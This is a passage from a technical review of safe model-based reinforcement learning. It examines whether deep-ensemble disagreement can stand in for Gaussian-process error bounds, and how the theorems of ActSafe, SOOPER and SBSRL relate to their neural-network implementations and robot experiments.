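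This method replaces the known bound with an assumption about extra smoothness, which is easier to justify than a specific number. But it does not cover the squared exponential kernel, and it needs noiseless measurements at points spread over the whole domain, all of which must be safe to measure. These conditions hold when f is, for example, a control law that is slow to compute but that a computer can evaluate anywhere. A safe learner can't meet them, because it needs B to determine where it can safely measure.

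## What a deep ensemble measures, and why no comparable theorem covers it

An exact GP needs a norm bound, which engineers rarely know, and computing time that grows with the cube of the number of measurements, because it has to invert a matrix with one row and one column for each measurement. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) taught a simulated robot to walk, starting from 4 million recorded steps. The matrix alone would fill 128 terabytes for that many measurements. A neural network instead trains on small batches of data, and its prediction time doesn't depend on the amount of training data.

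Chua and colleagues give a second reason for preferring networks. A robot's motion changes abruptly when its foot hits the ground, and common kernels represent such jumps badly. Single networks could represent complicated motion but overfitted small data sets, and ensembles reduced the overfitting. On a simulated running robot, Chua and colleagues' ensemble needed 8 times fewer samples than one leading algorithm without a dynamics model, and 125 times fewer than another.

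### How an ensemble produces an error bar

Each of the M networks outputs a prediction μₘ(x) and a variance σₘ²(x). Training adjusts the weights to minimise this quantity, added up over the measurements:

½ ln σₘ²(x) + (y − μₘ(x))² / (2σₘ²(x))

The first term penalises large variances. The second penalises errors, more heavily when the network outputs a small variance. For a given error, the sum is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so the network learns to output the typical squared error at x. With enough data, this is the variance of the noise.

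Lakshminarayanan and colleagues average the predictions to get μ*(x), and combine the variances with a formula that is equivalent to

σ*²(x) = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ²(x) + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ(x) − μ*(x))²

The first term, the average noise variance, is the aleatoric part. The second term is the epistemic part, and its square root is the disagreement, written s(x) below. Suppose five networks predict the car's stopping gap at 4 m/s as 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 metres, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The average prediction is 0.5 metres, the disagreement is 0.23 metres and the total standard deviation is 0.25 metres.

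Training fits all the networks to the same measurements, so they should agree near the data. Elsewhere, each network's prediction depends on its starting weights and on how it extrapolates. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that random starting weights and a random data order made the networks different enough. Training each network on its own random resample of the data, which contains on average only about 63% of the distinct measurements, made their results worse. Chua and colleagues did resample, and found five networks sufficient in all their experiments. They also warn that the variance a network outputs is arbitrary far from its training data, so in unexplored regions the learner can use only the disagreement between networks to judge its uncertainty.

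To predict a trajectory, Chua and colleagues simulate many copies of the system, each moving according to one of the networks. A copy can keep its network throughout, which is consistent with f being one fixed function, or switch to a random network at every step. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) shows that switching can make the predicted motion look far more random than the real motion, because the networks' disagreement adds to the noise at each step. Its method instead merges the networks' predictions and stops a simulation when the accumulated uncertainty passes a threshold.

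Ensembles have worked well in practice. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls them simple but powerful, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) ranks them among the top methods for estimating uncertainty. The latter adds that critics fault their weak theoretical foundations. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues themselves wrote that it is not obvious when and why an ensemble should give good uncertainty estimates.

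### What a proof would need

The proof of the GP bound assumes that f lies in the kernel's function space, with a norm of at most B. Nobody makes a comparable assumption about an ensemble. The architecture limits which functions the networks can represent, but the engineer does not know whether f is one of them, or how far it may be from the functions that training tends to find. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term model inadequacy for the error that remains even with the best weights. If the track has a kerb that jolts the car, and all five networks are too small to represent the jolt, they may all smooth it out in the same way. More data will then make them agree more closely on a wrong answer.

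The GP proof can turn uncertainty into a limit on the error because, with exact measurements, σₜ(x) is the largest error that any function of norm 1 could produce at x. An ensemble's disagreement is the spread of a few functions that one training procedure found, not a maximum over all plausible functions. With only five networks, even the spread is a rough estimate. It also leaves out any error the networks share. If all five overestimate a gap by the same half a metre, their disagreement is zero. Frauenknecht and colleagues rule out shared errors by assuming that the ensemble is an unbiased estimator of the true dynamics wherever the disagreement is low enough, but the ensemble's output cannot confirm that assumption.

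Noise is another reason the GP proof does not carry over to neural networks. The weights in a GP's prediction depend only on the inputs, so the gambler in the proof can fix each stake before the noise arrives. Training a network adapts its internal features to the readings, including their noise. The stakes would then depend on noise that has not yet arrived when the gambler must fix them.

Networks trained on the same readings also share the noise in them. In the earlier example, the car repeats a test only after a low reading, so its average is 0.025 metres too high in expectation. Every network will fit roughly the same average, so their disagreement will not reveal the bias. The same happens with a single reading that is off by 0.1 metres. A GP with λ = 0.01 keeps a standard deviation of about 0.1 metres at that input, but networks that all fit the reading exactly do not disagree there.

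Finally, the learner needs its error bars to shrink where it collects data and to stay wide where it doesn't. For a GP, the information gain limits the sum of the standard deviations at the chosen inputs, so they must fall on average. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that exploration bonuses based on information gain fall to zero as the learner becomes certain about its environment. That theory concerns Bayesian models, and the paper uses deep ensembles only as a practical approximation.

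Safety depends more on the error bars staying wide at inputs far from the data. A GP's error bars do so wherever the kernel value between the new input and every measured input is zero. An ensemble has no such rule, and even where its members still disagree, their disagreement may be much too small.

### A linear counterexample

A model with two weights is enough to show this. Let the true function be

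f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 5

Suppose all the data come from inputs with x₂ = 0. For instance, x₂ could be the wetness of the track, and the car has only driven in the dry. Assume also that the measurements are exact, so every one of them is zero.

Each ensemble member is a linear model with weights v₁ and v₂, which start as random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Gradient descent changes v₂ in proportion to the sum of (prediction − y)·x₂ over the data. Since x₂ is zero at every data point, this sum is zero and v₂ never changes. Training does move v₁ to its correct value of 0.

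At the input (0, 1), each member predicts its own starting value of v₂. The predictions average about zero, with a spread of about 0.1. The true value is 5, so the error is about fifty times the spread. Neither driving for longer in the dry nor resampling the data helps, because x₂ is still 0 in every example.

Many programmers add weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. The data don't constrain v₂, so weight decay shrinks it to zero in every member. The spread at (0, 1) then vanishes, while the error stays at 5. The ensemble now shows no uncertainty about wet tracks, although its training data include no measurements of them.

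A GP with the kernel k(x, x′) = 0.01 x·x′, where x·x′ is the inner product x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′, has standard deviation √0.01 = 0.1 at (0, 1) before any data. The kernel value between (0, 1) and any input with x₂ = 0 is zero, so the data do not change this. The GP thus has the same prediction and spread as the ensemble without weight decay. But in this kernel's function space, the norm of f is 5/0.1 = 50. A valid B must be at least 50, and with exact measurements β equals B.

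| Model | Spread at (0, 1) | Multiplier | Error bar | Does it reach 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.1 | 2 | ±0.2 | No |
| Ensemble with weight decay | 0 | any | 0 | No |
| GP with B = 2 | 0.1 | 2 | ±0.2 | No |
| GP with B = 50 | 0.1 | 50 | ±5 | Yes |

The GP is no better than the ensemble at detecting that wet tracks are different. Its band is valid in the last row only because the engineer stated a correct limit on how strongly f can depend on x₂. With a wrong limit, as in the third row, the GP fails in the same way as the ensemble. But to use the GP theorem, the engineer must state B. In the ensemble, the corresponding assumption is the standard deviation of the starting weights, which programmers usually choose to make training work well.

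A safe learner is especially likely to collect data like this, because it will avoid wet tracks if they might be dangerous.

### Ensembles of very wide networks

Real networks are not linear, but very wide ones are nearly linear in their weights during training. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) uses this near-linearity to derive what a trained ensemble converges to as the layers become infinitely wide.

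Two kernels describe such a network. The starting kernel κ(x, x′) describes it before training, when its weights are random and its output is a draw from a GP with kernel κ. The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) determines how much a training step on a measurement at x′ changes the prediction at x. It is the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs at x and x′ with respect to the weights. In the infinitely wide limit, Θ stays constant during training.

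Let X be the list of measured inputs, y the readings and f₀ the network's random function before training. If training on the squared error runs until it converges, the final function is

f_∞(x) = f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (f₀(X) − y)

The network starts from f₀ and subtracts a correction. At the measured inputs, the correction removes the whole difference between f₀ and the readings. Elsewhere, Θ determines how much of the correction carries over. With the weights a = Θ(X, X)⁻¹Θ(X, x), the average prediction over infinitely many networks and the squared disagreement are

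μ(x) = aᵀy

s²(x) = κ(x, x) − 2aᵀκ(X, x) + aᵀκ(X, X)a

The prediction matches that of a GP with kernel Θ and λ = 0. The disagreement is the typical error from using the weights a to predict a random starting function at x from its values at the measured inputs. It does not depend on the readings y, so, as with a GP, surprising data do not widen the error bar.

The disagreement is not the standard deviation of a GP with kernel Θ, because the starting functions come from κ. He and colleagues conclude that a standard ensemble has no interpretation as a Bayesian posterior, the distribution that remains after updating a prior on the data, unless one kernel is a multiple of the other. For example, suppose there is one measured input x₁, and

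- κ is 1 at each input and 0.9 between x and x₁
- Θ is 2 at each input and 1.4 between them

The weight a is then 0.7, and the disagreement at x is √(1 − 1.26 + 0.49) ≈ 0.48. A GP with kernel κ would have a standard deviation of 0.44, and one with kernel Θ, which makes the same prediction as the ensemble, would have 1.01. He et al. prove that the ensemble's disagreement is always at least the first GP's standard deviation and at most the second's.

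In this limit, part of the GP proof does carry over. If the readings are exact and f belongs to the function space of κ, the error is the inner product of f with κ(x, ·) − Σᵢ aᵢκ(xᵢ, ·). The squared norm of that function is s²(x), so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B s(x)

where B bounds the norm of f under κ. But the inequality requires infinitely wide networks, infinitely many of them, and training until convergence. It also brings back the norm bound, which an engineer is even less likely to know for a network's starting kernel than for a kernel chosen by hand. And it does not survive noise. At a measured input, μ reproduces the noisy reading exactly and s is zero, so no multiplier is large enough. (Theorems for neural bandits, which choose actions using a network's predictions, avoid this by computing the error bar from the tangent kernel instead of from disagreement.)

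The linear counterexample is a special case because κ = 0.01 x·x′ is a multiple of Θ = x·x′, which makes the ensemble without weight decay an exact Bayesian posterior. Its prediction is still off by fifty standard deviations. A Bayesian posterior is right on average over functions drawn from the prior, and this prior almost never produces a weight of 5. Making ensembles Bayesian is therefore not enough to make them safe for a particular car.

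### Adding a random prior

Bayesian corrections can still remove some of the worst failures. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) considered learners that have never received a reward. All the recorded rewards are then zero, so the members of an ordinary ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, which gives the learner no reason to try anything new. A safe learner can have a similar problem with costs. If it learns the cost function from data and no drive so far has ended in a crash, every recorded cost is zero, and the ensemble members may all predict that crashes never happen.

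Osband and colleagues add a second network with random weights, called a prior function, to each member. Training leaves this network fixed and adjusts only the member's other network, so that the sum of the two fits the data. The trained network compensates for the random one near the data, so the members agree there, but nothing makes it compensate far from the data, so the random networks keep the members apart. Each member also trains on readings with its own artificial noise, so the members no longer agree perfectly on a single noisy reading.

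For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues prove that each member trained this way is an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior. They have no such proof for deep networks.

In the wet-track example, a random prior prevents weight decay from removing the disagreement. The decay acts only on the trainable weight, so the random weight on x₂ keeps its initial value. If the random weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the spread at (0, 1) stays at 0.1, which is far too small. If they have a standard deviation of 5, the spread is about 5, and an error bar of two spreads easily covers the true value. The scale of the prior thus plays the same role as B, and the engineer has to choose it without having seen a wet track.

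He et al. correct the mismatch between the two kernels with a related method. They add a random, untrainable function to each member, chosen so that in the wide limit the member's starting function is a draw from a GP with kernel Θ instead of κ. After training, each member is a sample from the posterior of that GP. The extra computation is negligible. In the wide limit, the resulting ensemble's spread is never smaller than a standard ensemble's, and in the numerical example above it would be 1.01 instead of 0.48.

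Their experiments used networks of ordinary width. On a curve with 20 data points in two clusters, the standard ensemble was overconfident away from the data, while the modified one closely matched the exact GP posterior. They also trained ensembles on the first 700,000 flights of 2008 to predict delays, then tested them on flights from progressively later in the year. The modified ensembles did slightly worse on flights soon after the training period, but their performance fell less as the data changed.

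Results on images were mixed. When ensembles trained on handwritten digits were also tested on pictures of letters, the modified ones made over 15% fewer errors among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.6, but they made about 0.2% more errors on ordinary digits. A harder test with colour photographs and house numbers showed no clear difference between the methods. He and colleagues acknowledge that their theory ignores how the tangent kernel of a finite network changes during training.

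### Disagreement as a measure of network size

A more recent theory gives reason to doubt that disagreement measures a lack of data at all. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies random feature models, networks whose early layers keep their random starting weights while training adjusts only the last layer. Each model has more features (D) than measurements (N), so it can fit the data exactly.

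Dern and colleagues prove that the average of infinitely many such models is identical to a single infinitely wide model. The disagreement is therefore the typical difference between the predictions of a finite model and an infinitely wide one. It measures how much the prediction would change if the network were larger. A lack of data may increase this quantity, but the definition does not make the two equivalent.

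If the random features are Gaussian, the two do coincide up to a factor. The squared disagreement is then

s²(x) = σ²(x) ‖h‖² / (D − N − 1)

where σ²(x) is the variance of a GP with the corresponding kernel and h is the infinitely wide model fitted to the data. The disagreement is large where the GP's error bar is large, which is good news for ensembles. But its size depends on the number of features. With N = 6 and ‖h‖ = 10, the disagreement is 0.72σ(x) for 200 features, 0.22σ(x) for 2,000 and 0.07σ(x) for 20,000. The ensemble becomes more confident without any new data.

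The formula also shows how much smaller this disagreement is than a safe error bar. h has the same norm as the smoothest function through the data, so its norm is never larger than that of f. A valid B is therefore at least ‖h‖, and the GP's error bar Bσ(x) is at least √(D − N − 1) times the disagreement. With 6 measurements and 200 features, this factor is about 14.

The features of real networks are not Gaussian. For the more realistic ReLU features, Dern and colleagues found that the ensemble's disagreement and the GP's standard deviation have clearly different shapes across the input range, so no single rescaling turns one into the other. They advise caution in using ensembles where safety is critical. They also cite earlier experiments in which an ensemble of four image-recognition networks made much the same predictions as one network four times as wide, on both familiar and unfamiliar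 images.

This result is compatible with the wide limit of He and colleagues, in which disagreement persists however wide the networks are, because the two theories describe different sources of disagreement. The last layer of a random feature model starts at zero, so the members differ only in their random features, and those differences average out as the model gets wider. The networks of He and colleagues start as different random functions, and the differences between these functions persist as the width grows. Practical networks have both sources, and their proportions probably depend on the starting weights and the width. Neither theory covers the networks that programmers use for safe exploration, which are of moderate size and have early layers that also learn.

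### Measurements off the training data

Without a comparable theorem, the evidence has to come from experiments, and their results conflict. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines ensembles of networks that process graphs, such as diagrams of molecules. Their epistemic uncertainty fell almost to zero on both regression and classification tasks, while their aleatoric uncertainty remained relatively large. The ensembles still gave slightly better probabilistic predictions than single networks, but the improvement came almost entirely from averaging, which made the predictions more accurate. On some data sets the predictions improved while the calibration got worse.

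The epistemic part should be small when data are plentiful, but the paper attributes its small size to members that all learn nearly the same function. This is the failure that matters for a safe learner. The paper does not test models of robot dynamics, where ensembles may behave differently.

The results for dynamics are more encouraging. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a real one-wheeled robot that learned to race from an ensemble model and, after only 11 minutes of driving, beat a conventional predictive controller by a wide margin. This shows that ensemble models can be accurate enough to learn from on real hardware, although the robot's goal was speed, not safety.

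Eisele and colleagues tested more directly whether low disagreement implies a small error. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, trains a safety filter that replaces dangerous actions with the nearest acceptable ones. The filter must keep the system away from failures and within the set of state-action pairs where the uncertainty of an ensemble of seven networks is below a threshold.

The uncertainty measure combines the disagreement s with the networks' merged noise variance σ̄². For a single state coordinate, it depends on the remaining variance

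σ̄²s² / (σ̄² + s²)

This measure is zero when the networks agree and rises as they disagree, but it never exceeds σ̄². For the five predictions of the stopping gap above, the remaining standard deviation is 0.09 metres, while the disagreement is 0.23 metres. The measure is therefore useful as a warning signal but not as an error bar around the prediction.

In the test, a simulated cart had to carry an upright pole towards the end of a track. Eisele and colleagues took the models from the first five rounds of one training run and evaluated them on two grids of 6,561 states each, with 32 random actions per state, for a total of about two million comparisons between predicted and true next states. Wherever a model counted as certain, its error was below 0.01. The certain set was also considerably smaller than the region where the model was accurate, so the threshold was on the cautious side.

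The cart failed at most once in each of ten complete training runs. On both the cart and the walking robot, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the comparison algorithms. Frauenknecht and colleagues nevertheless say the method gives no rigorous guarantees.

The results of the accuracy test may not generalise. The test covers two flat slices through a four-dimensional state space, in one training run, and it measures single-step error, while a filter has to predict many steps ahead. Most importantly, the ensemble started with very good data. Eisele and colleagues trained it on 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walking robot, replacing every second action with a random one so that the data covered the range of possible actions. This largely rules out the situation in the wet-track example, where one input never varied. But they collected the data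 without any safety constraints, which a learner that has to be safe from its first action could not do.

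## From theorem to large-scale code: ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL

Unlike Dyna-SAuR, three other recent algorithms, ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL, each have a safety theorem, but it covers a different version of the algorithm from the one that uses neural networks. Each paper proves that its algorithm is safe with a GP, or with any model assumed to be well-calibrated. For larger problems, it replaces that model with a deep ensemble and tests the result experimentally.

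### H-UCRL: calibration as an assumption

The pattern goes back to H-UCRL, an algorithm without a safety constraint. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020) developed it in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* to keep learners from settling for inaction too early. Suppose a motor must swing a pendulum upright and is penalized for every action. The reward for reaching the top, averaged over all the models that fit the data, may look too small to outweigh the penalties, so an ordinary learner leaves the pendulum hanging.

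H-UCRL instead looks for the policy that does best under the most favourable model in the confidence band. Searching over all those models directly is intractable, so Curi and colleagues write each one as

f̃(x, a) = μ(x, a) + β σ(x, a) η(x, a), with η between −1 and 1

and let the planner choose η as if it were a second action. If the band puts the next position at 0.2 ± 0.05, then η = 1 means that the planner counts on 0.25. In this form, standard planning methods can handle the problem.

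Curi and colleagues bounded the lost reward for any well-calibrated model. They note that neural networks are not well calibrated in general, though they can be recalibrated on data. They then ran the algorithm with GPs and with two kinds of ensemble, and it reliably swung up the pendulum with all of them.

If the confidence band is too narrow, H-UCRL may miss a good policy and earn less reward. The three safe algorithms rely on the same assumption, but a band that is too narrow can lead them to classify a policy as safe when it would cause a crash.

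### ActSafe: the worst model in the band

ActSafe works in a CMDP with budget d. Let J_c(π, f) be the expected total cost of policy π under dynamics f. In the form that As and colleagues implement, the learner may run π only if

J_c(π, f̃) ≤ d for every f̃ in the band

If the band contains the true f, this condition also applies to the true expected cost, so the safety proof, like the Lyapunov one, doesn't need a kernel. A kernel matters for the other half of the theorem, which guarantees a nearly optimal policy after finitely many episodes. The required number of episodes grows with the sixth power of the episode length. This factor alone is 10¹⁸ for the 1,000-step episodes in the larger experiments.

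ActSafe first chooses the allowed policies that lead through the most uncertain states. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward.

The band contains infinitely many functions, so the code has to approximate the condition. In the GP version, the program simulates each plan 30 times, draws every next state from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and takes the largest total cost. This estimate can be far too optimistic, because the program draws a new error at every step and these errors mostly cancel.

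For example, suppose the car's position accumulates the model's errors over 25 steps, with σ = 0.01 metres at each step. A function in the band with β = 2 can be wrong by 0.02 metres in the same direction at every step, for a total of 0.5 metres. With β = 17, the total is 4.25 metres. The independent draws give a total error with a standard deviation of only 0.05 metres, and the largest of 30 such errors is about 0.1 metres on average. The simulated worst case is therefore about a fifth of the drift allowed by the narrower band and a fortieth of that allowed by the wider one.

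The GP version nevertheless violated no constraints in ten episodes on a simulated pendulum with a speed limit and a cart with a position limit. A variant that planned using only the mean prediction did violate them.

For robots that see through a camera, As and colleagues use an ensemble and a different approximation. They follow the ensemble's predictions and add a penalty to the cost of each step:

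c(x, a) + λ ‖σ(x, a)‖

Here ‖σ‖ is the length of the vector of disagreements, one for each coordinate of the learned state. Earlier theory shows that a suitable λ makes the penalised cost at least as high as the true cost, but As and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune.

ActSafe's large-scale code also drops the initial set of safe policies. A network with random weights contains no information about the robot, so training starts with 200,000 steps of data collection, less than 5% of the total, without any safety requirement. After this warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraints far less than the comparison algorithms on navigation tasks, but it still violated them at times. In three harder tasks with sparse rewards, it exceeded the budget once.

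A simulator can replace the warm-up. In another test, the learner trained for 300,000 steps in one environment and then moved to a second with different motors and floor friction. The transfer was not always safe without the penalty or with a less careful optimiser.

### SOOPER: a penalty on uncertainty and a fallback

SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, keeps the penalty but uses a value of λ derived so that the penalised cost is provably an upper bound. It also adds a cautious policy prior π̂ that takes over when the budget is at risk of being exceeded.

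In this setting, costs k steps ahead count with weight ρᵏ, where ρ is slightly below 1. Let Q(x, a) be the predicted total cost of taking action a in state x and following π̂ from then on. The prediction uses the mean model μ and adds λ‖σ‖ at every step. It is at least as high as the expected cost under the worst model in the band if

λ = C ρ/(1 − ρ) · (1 + √d_x) β/σ_w

where d_x is the number of state coordinates, σ_w is the standard deviation of the process noise, and C is the larger of the maximum cost per step and the maximum kernel value.

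The noise appears in the denominator because the same difference between two models can matter more when there is less noise, which requires a larger penalty. If the models predict next states that differ by much less than the noise, their next-state distributions overlap almost completely. The expected future costs are then almost the same, even if the cost function has sharp edges.

This λ is far too large to use. With C = 1, ρ = 0.99, d_x = 4, β = 17 and σ_w = 0.1, it is about 50,000. Suppose the prior never causes cost and the budget is 25. The penalties add up to λ‖σ‖/(1 − ρ), so the predicted total stays within the budget only if ‖σ‖ is below about 0.000005, one twenty-thousandth of the noise. Since σ shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of nearby measurements, that would take hundreds of millions of measurements around every state. Until then, SOOPER would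 be safe only because it would always follow its prior.

Before each action, the learner adds the cost it has already incurred to the predicted cost Q of taking the action and then following the prior. If the sum is below the budget d, the learner takes the action. Otherwise it switches to the prior for the rest of the episode. Suppose the budget is 15, the car's collisions have cost 9 so far, and discounting is negligible. An action with a predicted cost of 4 and penalties of 1 brings the total to 14, so the car may take it. An action with a predicted cost of 5 and penalties of 2 would bring the total to 16, so the car switches to its prior.

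As long as the test passes, the learner can hand over to the prior at the next step and still keep the expected cost within the budget. The safety theorem follows from this. If the model is well-calibrated, the expected cost stays within d in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ.

The learner also has to find a better policy than the prior. It trains in simulation, where any action that would trigger the switch ends the episode and gives a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the prior would still collect. Breaking the budget therefore never earns more than following the prior, so an ordinary unconstrained reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration.

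Wendl and colleagues prove that the total reward lost over N episodes grows at most on the order of γ^(7/2) √N, where γ is the information gain. This bound guarantees that the average loss per episode vanishes only if γ⁷ grows more slowly than N. For a Matérn kernel, the smoothness ν must therefore exceed three times the number of inputs. A car with four state coordinates and two controls would need ν > 18, which describes an extremely smooth function. The squared exponential kernel meets the condition in any dimension.

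### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

In the code, the disagreement of a neural ensemble replaces σ, and λ is again tuned. The theorems assume that the cost function is known, while the code learns it from data. Wendl and colleagues sketch an extension of the proof to unknown costs, which uses the upper end of a confidence band for the cost and assumes that the cost function also lies in an RKHS. The race car's cost function jumps from zero to the car's kinetic energy at the edge of an obstacle, so it violates this assumption for a smooth kernel, as well as the original theorem's requirement that the cost function be Lipschitz continuous.

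Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car. They trained each prior on dynamics that differed from the test dynamics, for example in pole length or motor strength. SOOPER met the constraint throughout learning on all five tasks and performed at least as well as any competitor that also met it. It also met the constraint when swinging up a pole from camera images.

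Another test departed from the theory's assumption of additive Gaussian noise. The actions ranged from −1 to 1, and the simulator disturbed each one by a random amount of up to 0.25. SOOPER still met the constraints.

An ablation varied λ on the cart-pole task. Raising λ made the learner satisfy the constraint more reliably, with a small loss of reward. The theory predicts this trade-off but doesn't provide a usable value for λ. In a simulator, one can try several values and discard those that lead to violations, but on a real machine λ is no easier to tune by trial and error than β.

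The most demanding test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller acted 60 times a second, with delays in the motors and the position measurements. The prior came from a physics simulator. Over five runs with different random seeds, SOOPER ended with about twice the prior's reward and met the constraint throughout learning. Wendl and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prior trained on 25,000 recorded steps, roughly ten minutes of driving, and again reported no violations.

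The switching rule gives SOOPER some protection even if its ensemble is badly wrong. The first part of the sum is the cost the learner has already incurred, so once that part alone reaches the budget, the prior takes over regardless of what the networks predict. This limits harm that builds up gradually, such as from repeatedly brushing against a tyre. It can't prevent a single violent crash, because the learner measures that cost only afterwards.

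### SBSRL: planning for several sampled models

SBSRL is the algorithm that Vignola and colleagues introduced for the car and tyres. It avoids both the search for the worst model and the huge penalty. Before learning starts, it draws M complete functions from the GP's prior distribution, and every policy must then stay within the budget under all of them:

J_c(π, fᵐ) ≤ d − Δ for m = 1, …, M

As data arrive, SBSRL clips each function to the current confidence band. If the band contains the true f, clipping can only move a function closer to f.

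As in the predictive controller of Prajapat and colleagues, the policies are safe if at least one of the sampled functions is close enough to f. Vignola and colleagues adapt that controller's bound on the number of samples to their problem. Define φ(ζ) by letting exp(−φ(ζ)) be the probability that a function drawn from a zero-mean GP stays within ζ of zero at every input. Moving the target from zero to a function of norm B reduces this probability by a factor of at most exp(B²/2). With d_x independent state coordinates, all of which have to match at once, one draw is close enough with probability at least

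p = exp(−d_x (B²/2 + φ(ζ)))

All M draws miss with probability at most (1 − p)^M. Setting this to δ gives the lemma:

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−d_x (B²/2 + φ(ζ))))

For B = 2, φ = 3 and δ = 0.05, a single state coordinate requires 444 functions. The number explodes with both B and the number of coordinates:

| State coordinates | B = 2 | B = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 444 | 5,415 |
| 2 | about 66,000 | about 9.8 million |
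| 4 | about 1.45 billion | about 3.2 × 10¹³ |

Even these figures are optimistic, because φ = 3 corresponds to a loose match. The margin Δ has to cover the remaining difference between f and the closest sample, and for episodes of T steps with a maximum cost of C per step, it is

Δ = ζ √d_x T² C/σ_w

With four coordinates, T = 100, C = 1 and σ_w = 0.1, the margin is 200,000ζ. Keeping the margin at 1 requires a sample that matches f to within 0.000005 everywhere. If k(x, x) = 1, the chance that a random function comes that close to zero at any given input is about 4 in a million, so φ is at least 12.4. For B = 2, the lemma then requires more than 10²⁵ functions.

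The lemma is a worst-case result. A close match is sufficient for safety but not necessary, since for each dangerous policy, some sampled model only has to predict a safety cost at least as high as the true one. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples work in practice. The lemma adds a guarantee for one fixed f, whereas ordinary scenario methods, which also plan for a set of sampled systems, guarantee safety only for most systems from the same distribution.

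SBSRL's safety guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. One δ accounts for the chance that the band misses f, and the other for the chance that no sample is close.

SBSRL requires each policy to visit states with a minimum total uncertainty, instead of giving a bonus for exploration. If the most rewarding safe policy already does so, the requirement changes nothing. When no safe policy can meet the requirement any longer, the learner stops and returns the most rewarding safe policy. The second theorem guarantees that this policy is nearly optimal among those the learner could reach from the initial safe policies through a continuous series of safe policies.

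### Thirty samples and five networks

The GP experiments use M = 30 samples. For B = 2 and φ = 3, the lemma guarantees only an 18% chance that at least one sample is close for a single state coordinate. For four coordinates, such as a cart's position and speed and a pole's angle and angular speed, the guaranteed chance is about 6 in 100 million.

The main experiments also use ActSafe's scheme, in which the program draws a new error at every step instead of drawing a complete function. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover this scheme. On the pendulum and the cart, this version had no constraint violations over five seeds and came close to the best possible reward. A baseline that enforced the constraint only for the mean prediction violated it on both tasks.

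Vignola and colleagues also compared this scheme with two others that do draw complete functions. Drawing them once from the prior, as in the theorem, caused no violations. Drawing new functions from the updated GP in each episode caused small violations on the cart. The largest excess over the budget of 1.5 averaged 0.0254 over the five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.0568. These two numbers imply that only one seed exceeded the budget, by about 0.13. The theory covers this variant if the number of samples is large enough, so the small violation illustrates what can happen with 30 samples.

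For larger systems, SBSRL uses an ensemble of five networks and requires the predicted cost to stay within the budget for each of them. Vignola and colleagues call this version an empirical heuristic that "does not inherit the GP theorems". The lemma requires independent draws from a distribution with a known minimum probability of producing a function close to f. Five networks trained on the same data are not independent in this sense. They may share the same error, and none of them might be close to f.

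The experiments ran the ensemble version of SBSRL on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot. Each task had 25 runs, five from each of five starting models trained on the same recorded data. SBSRL stayed within the budget in all episodes and earned more reward than SOOPER and the other safe baselines. The mean-only baseline earned about as much reward but satisfied the constraints less consistently. On the cart, five networks were enough, and larger ensembles stayed further from the limit but performed slightly worse.

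Vignola and colleagues also ran SBSRL on the real race car. To compensate for the delays, the model's input included recent measurements and actions, 45 numbers in all, far more than a GP usually handles. They first trained the ensemble on 25,000 steps collected with a safe but suboptimal policy, then continued training on the car for 75 episodes, with three seeds. SBSRL improved on the initial policy and stayed within the budget, while the mean-only version had higher costs during training.

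### How strong the evidence is

Two algorithms stayed within their budgets on walking robots, navigation tasks and a real car, with systems too large for the GP methods. Comparison with the mean-only baselines also shows that accounting for the model's uncertainty makes a difference. It does not show that the ensemble's error bar is large enough, since even one that is much too small can prevent some of the violations that a learner without any would cause.

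There are too few runs to confirm a small failure probability. As with SafeOpt, a whole learning run counts as one trial, however many episodes it contains. With 95% confidence, a series of independent runs without a failure rules out only failure probabilities above the following values:

| Clean runs | Failure probability still possible |
|---|---|
| 3 (SBSRL on the car) | 63% |
| 5 (SOOPER on the car) | 45% |
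| 25 (SBSRL on each simulated task) | 11% |

Confirming a failure probability of at most 5% would take 59 runs without a failure, and confirming at most 1% would take 299. The 25 simulated runs provide less evidence than 25 independent runs would, because they share one data set for each task.

The constraints were fairly mild as well. In ActSafe's navigation experiments, the budget was 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps, so a robot could spend 25 steps in a hazard zone and stay within the budget. In the SBSRL experiments, the race car's budget allowed light contact with the tyres. The tests also began with favourable data or a good prior. In simulation, the SBSRL learner could start from data collected by a possibly unsafe policy.

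Both the theorems and the tests concern expected cost. Wendl and colleagues estimated it in simulation by averaging over 128 trajectories, so a policy that crashes badly in one of them can still count as safe. On the real car, each new policy had too few runs for a precise estimate of its expected cost.

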